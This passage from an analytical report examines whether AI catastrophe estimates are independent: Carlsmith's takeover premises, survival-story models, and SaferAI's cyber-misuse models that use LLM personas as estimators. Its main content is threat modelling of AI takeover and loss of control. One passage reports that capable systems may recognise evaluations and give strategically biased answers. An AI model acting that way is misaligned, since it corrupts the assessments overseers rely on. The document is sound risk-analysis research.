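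Most of the people involved also come from one community. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that he is too. His employer commissioned the reviews. Froolow wrote both essays for prize competitions run by funders in the same community. The announcement of the first competition gave Carlsmith's report as an example of good practice, so a competitor who wanted to be understood had an obvious reason to start from the same list of premises.

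Estimates can also rely on the same evidence. Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is based partly on investigations of AI progress by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. If other people base their forecasts on that work, a mistake in it will push several estimates in the same direction, much as a bias in one satellite record can affect every climate model tuned to it.

The answers within each set are also dependent, since a person who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one expert gives each of the six premises a 20% probability and another gives each 60%. Their totals are 0.006% and 4.7%, which average 2.3%. If an analyst first averages their answers to each question, the result is 40% six times and a total of only 0.4%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that answers are probably linked in this way, but the Analytica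 model treats them as unrelated. When several people have answered the same six questions, it is safer to multiply each person's answers before averaging across people.

### Reasons not to worry too much

A shared list of premises restricts estimates less than a shared cloud formula does. If the outcome is defined as all six premises being true, its probability is, by logic, the product of the six conditional probabilities. If a person's probabilities are consistent, any other correct way of dividing up the same outcome gives the same probability. The list then organises people's opinions without determining them, as a shared questionnaire would.

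Carlsmith tried merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. He doubts that this guards against bias very well, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to make his answers consistent. Froolow's survey offers somewhat broader evidence. Its respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answers roughly matched the products of their answers for the separate steps. But they gave both in one questionnaire, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other.

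If people's probabilities are inconsistent, the list of premises can affect the total. Carlsmith mentions that people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Somebody who never goes above 90% will give at most 73% to an outcome with three premises and 53% to one with six, even if every premise is practically certain. Carlsmith replies that a short list can hide how many things have to happen. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too low a probability.

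The other argument against dependence is that the reviewers' answers differ widely, whereas a common template that forced people towards one result should have produced similar answers. In the distribution that the Analytica model fits to their answers, centred on the medians, about a tenth of experts are above 17% and a twentieth above 27%, while many others are far lower. With climate models, the usual danger is that analysts mistake copied agreement for confirmation, but these takeover estimates agree too little for that to be much of a risk.

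This is a good reply to the claim that the template determines people's conclusions. It does not address the omissions, which are the same for the reviewer who estimated 1% and the one who estimated 30%.

### Disagreement about the numbers and gaps in the list

Even a wide range of answers can understate the uncertainty. Disagreement about the six probabilities is parameter uncertainty, while doubt about whether these are the right six steps is structural uncertainty. The reviewers who doubted the list could have revealed some of the structural uncertainty, but their totals are blank. Removing them leaves a range that comes entirely from people willing to use the template.

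*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of key parameters are contested. Analysts mostly respond by describing several scenarios in words instead of building the uncertainty into an explicit probability model.

Two invented omissions show how much the structure can matter. The first is a separate route to catastrophe, with a probability of 5%, that nobody has on the list. If it is unrelated to the listed route, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes

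1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 9.9%,

using the unrounded product of 5.14%. The other omission is a safeguard that nobody has thought of and that would prevent the catastrophe half the time. It reduces 5.1% to 2.6%.

| Total from the six premises | With an omitted 5% route | With an omitted safeguard that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5.1% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 43% | 20% |

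Including the omitted route raises the optimist's risk sixfold but hardly changes the pessimist's. Nobody in the table could then honestly report a risk below 5%, which a reader could not tell from the original range of 1% to 40%. Adding the missing safeguard halves every figure, so the highest total is still 40 times the lowest, and comparing the answers would not reveal that omission either.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a discussion of one possible omitted route, gradual disempowerment, in which humanity slowly loses control over systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. This could happen without any AI system causing $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith set out to measure the risk from misaligned power-seeking, and says that there are other ways to worry about AI. Leaving out gradual disempowerment therefore counts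 as an omission only if someone mistakenly quotes his total, or the median of his reviewers, as the risk from AI in general.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which is older than Carlsmith's report, uses a different structure, the fault tree. This is a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of events that could cause it. Several events may all have to happen, or any one of them may be enough, so an analyst can add a new route without rebuilding the rest. But the model has its own omissions, because it covers only pathways in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, an idea that Carlsmith deliberately gives less emphasis.

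### Letting alignment come before catastrophe

Froolow's second essay tests one structural assumption while keeping most of the others. In Carlsmith's list, events happen in a fixed sequence, and time enters only through the 2070 deadline. Froolow turned the sequence into a race between three outcomes: an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment, or something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity. Whichever happens first prevents the others.

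The dates came from the 2022 survey, whose medians put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have the solution arrive too late, but about a fifth of the individual answers put the solution first. Froolow simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from the answers, and kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the structure.

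The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment.

Much of the drop in the probability of AI catastrophe in this model comes from other disasters happening first, so humanity does not become a third safer. Froolow also assumes that a single discovery solves alignment completely and that researchers mainly lack time. If they mainly lacked money or expertise, a delay would help less. Froolow admits that Carlsmith's simpler structure does not require a position on these questions.

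The model may also count progress on alignment twice. When Carlsmith gave his third premise 40%, he already considered that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If the survey's respondents reasoned the same way, their probabilities for the steps already included the chance that a solution arrives in time, and the race then subtracted it again. Settling this would require asking respondents how probable each step is if nobody has solved alignment yet.

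Even so, the comparison is useful because the two versions have the same steps and respondents and differ mainly in their assumption about timing. The result is therefore better evidence about how much timing matters than a second opinion on the overall risk would be.

### Starting from survival

A larger change comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They ask how humanity might survive, and propose four ways:

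- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity (oversight).

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. As in Carlsmith's argument, the analyst estimates the probability of each failure assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the probabilities. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

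Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for several imaginary people. The two in the middle rows favour different safeguards.

| Imaginary estimator | Chance that each safeguard works, in the order above | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
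| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine at each step, and so by a factor of 6,561 overall. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's position unreasonable, given the difficulties each safeguard faces, and conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, there must still be a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the risk down to 5%.

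These figures can't directly check Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years, while his cover the period to 2070. They also include misuse by terrorists, and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. The two lists also partly overlap. Both include whether powerful AI is feasible, whether people will refrain from building it, whether they can align it and whether they can stop it afterwards.

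The two structures differ most in how they treat omitted scenarios. Carlsmith's structure counts an omitted route to catastrophe as no catastrophe, so its total comes out too low, whereas the survival structure counts an omitted route to safety as destruction, so its total comes out too high. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung proposes using the first as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound.

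Dung's example of a missing route to safety is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, where none attacks because the others might stop it. Cappelen and colleagues would classify this as oversight. Dung objects that the classification makes no difference if nobody considered the scenario when estimating the chance that oversight works. Similarly, a category for "everything else" makes a list formally complete but gives no basis for estimating that category's probability.

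The proposal is attractive because it uses the direction of each estimate's error. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. But this test requires both estimates to cover the same outcome by the same date, and the published versions do not. The bounds also account only for missing scenarios. If Carlsmith's probabilities are too high, his total could exceed the true risk even if he left out some routes.

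The upper bound is also weak because, as Vredenburgh points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the survival model assumes humanity is safe once any one safeguard works. She draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, which are abrupt and large, and accumulative risks, which build up as AI weakens many connected systems. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risks to a financial crisis, which no single bank plans but which happens when the whole system gradually loses resilience until a shock brings it down.

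A technical plateau would not prevent this, because AI systems that never become extremely powerful could still make institutions fragile. Suppose that in 5% of the futures that the moderate optimist counts as safe, accumulated damage destroys humanity anyway. The risk rises from 6.25% to

6.25% + 0.05 × 93.75% ≈ 10.9%.

The survival structure can also miss routes to catastrophe, so its total is an upper bound only if the safeguards protect against every route that matters.

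### When the safeguards depend on each other

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines the figure of 6.25%, the chance that all four safeguards fail if each has a 50% chance of failing. Someone who knows nothing about the safeguards might choose 50% for each. Grossi thinks using 50% for oversight is a mistake, because that estimate assumes alignment has already failed. In Grossi's view, the most promising way to control powerful AI probably uses other AI, which works only if the other AI is aligned.

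Suppose half of oversight's 50% came from methods that need aligned AI. That half is now impossible, which leaves a 25% chance that oversight works and a 75% chance that it fails. The risk becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%,

half as high again as before (Grossi calls it an increase of roughly a third). If a third of oversight's chance depends on alignment, another third on a successful ban and the rest on neither, the risk is 10.4%.

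Grossi does not dispute the formula, in which each probability is already conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. He objects to entering 50% each time, as if those failures gave no information about the next safeguard. The exact figures depend on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a rule he acknowledges is controversial, but the general point does not depend on that rule. People who use any such list need to imagine the earlier failures in some detail, which Carlsmith also fears they find difficult.

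Some connections between premises are harder to fit into a sequence. Grossi describes a scenario in which people try to ban advanced AI after an accident and cut funding for research. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. The attempted ban therefore makes oversight less likely to work. An analyst could allow for this in the probability for oversight, but no step in the list would prompt anyone to think of it.

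Grossi also shows why it is difficult to set a general allowance for unknown safeguards. One extra safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the risk to 3.1%. If there turn out to be four, the risk drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no number or range for the unknown part has a sensible basis, so the total should be stated as conditional on the unknown part. Climate researchers face the same problem when they choose a discrepancy term, but they at least get rough guidance from comparing their models with today's weather.

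### Which of the climate methods carry over

Tracing ancestry works at least as well for these estimates as for climate models, because forecasters usually say whose premises and numbers they used, and a list of six sentences is much easier to compare than millions of lines of code. An analyst can then treat estimates that share both a list of premises and the probabilities assigned to them as near-copies. Estimates that share only the list should count for more as evidence about the probabilities, but for almost nothing as evidence that the list is complete.

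The practice of deliberately changing a model's structure also carries over. An analyst can reorder the steps, add a route, start from survival or merge several premises, and see how far the total moves. The estimators should be asked new questions after each change, since probabilities given for one structure may not mean the same thing in another. If the result depends heavily on the structure, reporting the totals separately is more informative than averaging them. An average of two lists would depend on how many people happened to use each, and counting every entry in a climate archive equally has the same problem.

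Comparing outputs is much less useful. A climate model produces hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a close match between two models is unlikely to be chance, whereas a takeover estimate produces only one total and a handful of probabilities. Two people could arrive at 5% for opposite reasons, one because powerful AI seems unlikely and the other because it seems easy to control. Their answers to the separate premises would show this difference, but six numbers per person are far too few to build a reliable family tree. Those numbers would also show only how similar the opinions are, not whether the errors are related.

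Nobody can calculate those errors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the lack of historical data as one source of uncertainty about AI, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no class of past events is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide a useful base rate. Without observations, researchers cannot weight the estimates by performance, draw a rank histogram or test a method on held-out data. Any effective number of estimates would also be a guess, because the formula requires the correlation between errors.

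Some premises will resolve before others. By 2070 at the latest, people will know whether anyone has built APS systems, and they could then give more weight to the forecasters who were right about that. But climate model weights based on one variable often fail for another, and weights for forecasters may fail in the same way. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an exercise in which superforecasters agreed with AI specialists on many quantitative predictions about future AI but still disagreed with the AI safety community about the risk, so a good record on those predictions would not have shown which group to believe about a takeover.

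## Whether AI misuse models built on one method are independent

In December 2025 SaferAI, which works on managing the risks of advanced AI, published nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. Carlsmith's list of premises spread because other people took it up, but these models all come from one organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

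### One template for nine kinds of attack

Each model estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each try 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The total is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per group to 30 and the chance of success to 8%, the total rises to $240 million. Uplift is the increase over a world without AI, here a factor of 2.4.

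The chance of success is also a product. Murray and colleagues take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. They select the tactics a scenario needs and assume the attack works only if every tactic succeeds.

For the world without AI, the researchers used historical data and had an expert review each model. To add AI, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They named the hardest benchmark task that an imaginary AI could solve, and asked what each factor would be if attackers had that AI.

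Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached answered these questions for one model, ransomware attacks on small firms. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates in each round, which takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

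The table shows how the LLM estimates changed the expected damage. The levels run from OC1, amateur hackers, to OC5, the most capable states.

| Scenario | Attackers | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords for resale | OC2 | Higher |
| Overloading a service | OC3 | Higher |
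| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

The best systems at the time solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, so the table does not describe today's stronger systems. The estimated damage was significantly higher still with an AI that could solve every task. None of the four factors was the main cause of uplift across the scenarios.

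The large rise for phishing deserves some suspicion because neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they also advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

The two falls are partly due to how the LLM estimators produced their numbers. Their stated reason for expecting less damage was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million but averages $2 million because of a few disasters. An estimator who answers "most likely $1.2 million, between $1 million and $1.5 million" has raised the most likely value but lowered the average. The same tendency reduced some of the factors in three other scenarios, where increases elsewhere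 outweighed it. Because one estimator supplied the numbers for all of these scenarios, they share this error.

Human experts and LLM estimators both estimated the ransomware model for small firms. The LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the experts' estimate of total uplift was sometimes more than ten times as large.

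The LLM estimators also agreed with each other more than the humans did. As the imaginary AI became more capable, the human experts allowed more for extreme outcomes, but the LLM estimators did not. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too similar to bring out different opinions.

### Why the total suffers most

The nine models estimate different risks, such as phishing and espionage, whereas climate models can all project the same quantity, global warming. It would not make sense to average the estimates for phishing and espionage, or to treat a rise in both as confirmation of either. The dependence between the models matters when someone adds the risks together.

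Take nine risks of equal size, each with a standard deviation as large as its expected damage, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The relative spread of the total, which is its standard deviation divided by its expected value, is

√[(1 + 8*r*) / 9].

The last column of the table assumes that the total follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that cannot fall below zero.

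| Correlation between the risks | Relative spread of the total | Chance that the total exceeds twice its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 11% |

The expected total damage is the same in every row, but a regulator who wants less than a 5% chance of damage above twice that amount would accept the first two rows and reject the others. Nobody has measured the correlation between SaferAI's nine risks, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

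Some of the correlation would be real, because ransomware, sabotage and espionage all become easier if AI gets better at finding software flaws. A correct model of the total should include that correlation. SaferAI's method partly does, because it uses the same benchmark scores in all nine models.

The rest would come from shared mistakes. If the LLM estimators' values for the other eight scenarios are as cautious as their values for ransomware, all eight scenario estimates are too low, and so is their total. A correlation of 0.5 in the formula would widen the range around that total but leave the total unchanged.

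Murray and colleagues do not publish a total for cyber risk, and say that a good one would need many more models. Some scenarios are also hard to separate. One model covers the theft of passwords for resale and counts the damage when buyers use them for ransomware, while another starts with thieves who buy passwords. Anyone adding up the results of models like these would have to avoid counting the same attack twice. But people will still ask for a total, because the method's developers want regulators to set risk thresholds with a basket of such models.

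Correlation between a single model's inputs can also change the expected damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attackers, each making one attempt, with a success rate of either 1% or 3%. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 2% = 4. If the high success rate always comes with the high number of attackers, it is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

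The method does avoid a related mistake by taking all the factors in each simulated case from the same expert, which preserves any consistent pessimism across that expert's estimates.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Using language models from different companies diversifies a panel of LLM estimators less than one might hope.

If two models both miss a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, they should pick the same one a third of the time by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that pairs did so 60% of the time on average. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more of their errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave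 the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but to an analyst of climate models, such close agreement would suggest that one was a renamed copy of the other.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. They report that Goel and colleagues likewise found more similar errors among more capable models. Replacing every estimator on a panel with a better one may therefore improve each estimate but make the panel less diverse.

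Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an effective number of models. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

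Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible readings that the models share. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test with firmer answers. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

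Forecasting is closer to what LLM estimators do. For 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are now known, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models. These figures are less alarming than they look, for the reason that made 0.5 the benchmark for some climate models: every error is measured from the same outcome. Suppose two people write down random probabilities, unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcomes, scored as 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between the two people's errors is

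0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86.

The high correlations show that averaging the three models would remove little of their error, but they are weak evidence that the models reason alike. Some of the models' training data probably contained answers, which further complicates the comparison.

### Five personas in one language model

All five specialists on SaferAI's panels were the same language model with different instructions, so the panels lacked even the diversity of using several companies' models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) measured how much difference such instructions make by putting SaferAI's ransomware questions to personas running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

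| Comparison | Difference in the first round (percentage points) | Difference after feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same language model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different language models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The feedback, a summary of the panel's estimates and arguments as in a Delphi study, removed most of the variation between personas but hardly any between language models. Five personas are therefore more like five runs of one climate model with slightly different settings than like five climate models.

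Language models from two different companies can make the same mistake if they are given the same briefing. In a question about the size of a ransom payment, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment itself, but four of the five personas on each language model started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the personas' reasoning, and rewording the question removed it. Comparing the two language models' answers would not have revealed the mistake, because both made it.

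LLM estimates can still be useful. Lorenz and Fritz hid the success rates of AI systems on three security benchmarks and asked the panels to predict them. The predictions from these two language models correlated with the real values at 0.91 to 0.98. On an earlier set of questions about malware, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of one human panel's on average, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17.

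The stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true benchmark value in only 39 to 80% of cases, so a panel with a good average can still be a poor guide to uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread before feedback and at disagreement between language models. Their study is not fully independent of SaferAI's, because Fritz is an author of both and the personas are adapted from SaferAI's.

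### What experts want from several risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, recommends using several risk models instead of searching for one best model, partly because different decisions need different models. For example, a regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a different model from a defender choosing between security measures.

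The workshop paper's other reason, which climate researchers also give for ensembles, is that agreement among models with different assumptions is grounds for more confidence. Disagreement can show which assumptions matter. The paper adds that models may disagree about the amount of damage and still agree that measure A works better than B and B better than C, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

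The same paper discusses reusable components. Groups could share lists of attack steps, standard descriptions of attackers or whole sections of a model, which would save work and make results easier to compare. The paper describes MITRE ATT&CK as a good start for cyberattacks but reports no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

The paper also warns that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Using LLMs as estimators is also circular, since they are built in much the same way as the systems whose danger they estimate. The paper adds that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and give strategically biased answers.

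### Reuse makes agreement easier to read and worth less

Suppose two groups model the same ransomware attack with the same list of steps and the same benchmark. If their totals differ, they can compare the steps to find where they disagree, which would be hard if each had invented its own structure. Agreement between their totals supports at most the probabilities they assigned to the steps, as with the estimates built on Carlsmith's list, because neither group tried other steps or another benchmark.

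Sharing a template can even produce agreement about which security measure is best. In a model that multiplies its factors, halving the success rate of any necessary step halves the estimated damage, while removing a third of the attackers cuts it by a third. The first measure therefore ranks above the second in every such model, whatever numbers the experts supply. But real attackers who fail at one step may try again or find another way in, so the first measure might achieve much less. Because the ranking follows from the multiplication rule, agreement among ten models that share the rule doesn't test whether the ranking is correct.

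The workshop paper suggests Bayesian model averaging as a way to combine models, and points to its success in weather forecasting. The method gives each model a weight proportional to

its probability before the data × the probability that it gave to the data.

For example, an analyst might consider two models equally plausible, one giving a 20% chance of a certain attack within a year and the other 60%. If the attack happens, their weights become 25% and 75%. Weather forecasters can make such a comparison every day. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the only new data are further years without one, which barely distinguish between models that all give it a low yearly probability. The weights then stay close to the analyst's initial choice. If the analyst started with equal weights, the result is nearly the same as model democracy.

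Ordinary cybercrime is a better case because it happens often. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses stayed flat, that would be significant evidence against the model. But victims often keep attacks quiet, sources disagree about losses, and incident databases rarely record whether the attacker used AI. The workshop paper predicts that the comparison with a world without AI will get harder as more attackers use AI. Bayesian averaging would also need rival models of the same quantity, and SaferAI's nine models don't meet that requirement.

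### Two methods that could add variety

Two other proposals differ from SaferAI's in more than their numbers. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for deciding whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear industry, to AI. The table is based on the summaries of both proposals in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and in Murray and colleagues.

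| Method | Starting point | How it combines the parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Scenarios defined by attacker, target and type of attack | Multiplies four factors | Expected yearly damage |
| Jackson and colleagues | Linked causes across the whole system, including defences | Probabilities that depend on other causes | Probability of crossing a threshold |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Features of the AI system and areas of possible harm | Traces paths from one to the other and rates them in broad bands | Risk levels in a report card |

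SaferAI, like Jackson and colleagues, draws its models as Bayesian networks, but its networks represent an attack as a series of necessary steps and leave out how defenders will react to attackers who use AI. Jackson and colleagues include defences as separate causes. If both methods gave a high risk for the same kind of attack, the result would be less likely to come from ignoring defenders.

Their approach has drawbacks. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. It can also need many estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten other yes-or-no events needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Some modelers will be tempted to get these from LLM estimators. If they do, the network will share a source of error with SaferAI's models despite its different structure.

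Wisakanto and colleagues' method is more helpful for finding missing scenarios. SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly for their historical prevalence, which favours familiar attacks. Under Wisakanto and colleagues' method, an assessor traces how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world could each lead to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms. This could reveal a route to harm that is missing from lists of past attacks, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios may become overwhelming.

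The two methods vary less in their arithmetic. For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it and that harm follows, each given the one before. Their broad bands also make agreement easy, since two estimates in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 can differ almost tenfold.

Members of all three teams wrote the workshop paper together. Sharing ideas probably improves their models, but it also means the three methods provide somewhat less independent evidence than they would if the teams had no contact.

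### What developers should record and vary

Anyone who builds a risk model of this kind can make its ancestry easy to trace by publishing a few facts with it:

- the source of the list of steps, and any steps that the developers considered and dropped
- the rule for combining the factors, and which factors it treats as independent
- the benchmarks, the date of the scores and the factors for which no benchmark was relevant
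- who gave each estimate, including the exact version of any language model, the prompts and the briefing
- the estimates before feedback as well as after it
- people, data and text in common with earlier models.

Developers should next vary these choices for a single scenario. Ransomware against small firms is a good candidate because human estimates already exist for it. Developers could replace the five personas with several companies' language models, then change the benchmark, then give the same question to a team that uses a different structure. Changing one thing at a time would show how much each matters. They should also combine some changes, because the effect of a new structure may depend on which estimators are used.

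When the simulation totals risk across scenarios, it should use the same estimator for all nine risks in each run. Suppose one estimator puts every risk at half its average value and another puts every risk at one and a half times that value. If the simulation picks an estimator separately for each risk, the differences mostly cancel and the relative spread of the total is 0.17. If it picks one estimator for all nine, the spread is 0.5, which reflects how much the estimators actually differ. The simulation still needs an explicit allowance for errors that both estimators share, applied to all nine risks at once.

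Parts of a model can be tested out of sample even if the whole model cannot. The workshop paper suggests trials that measure how much an AI helps novice hackers with a particular task. Developers should write down the model's prediction before such a trial and, if the prediction is wrong, check every other model that uses numbers from the same source.
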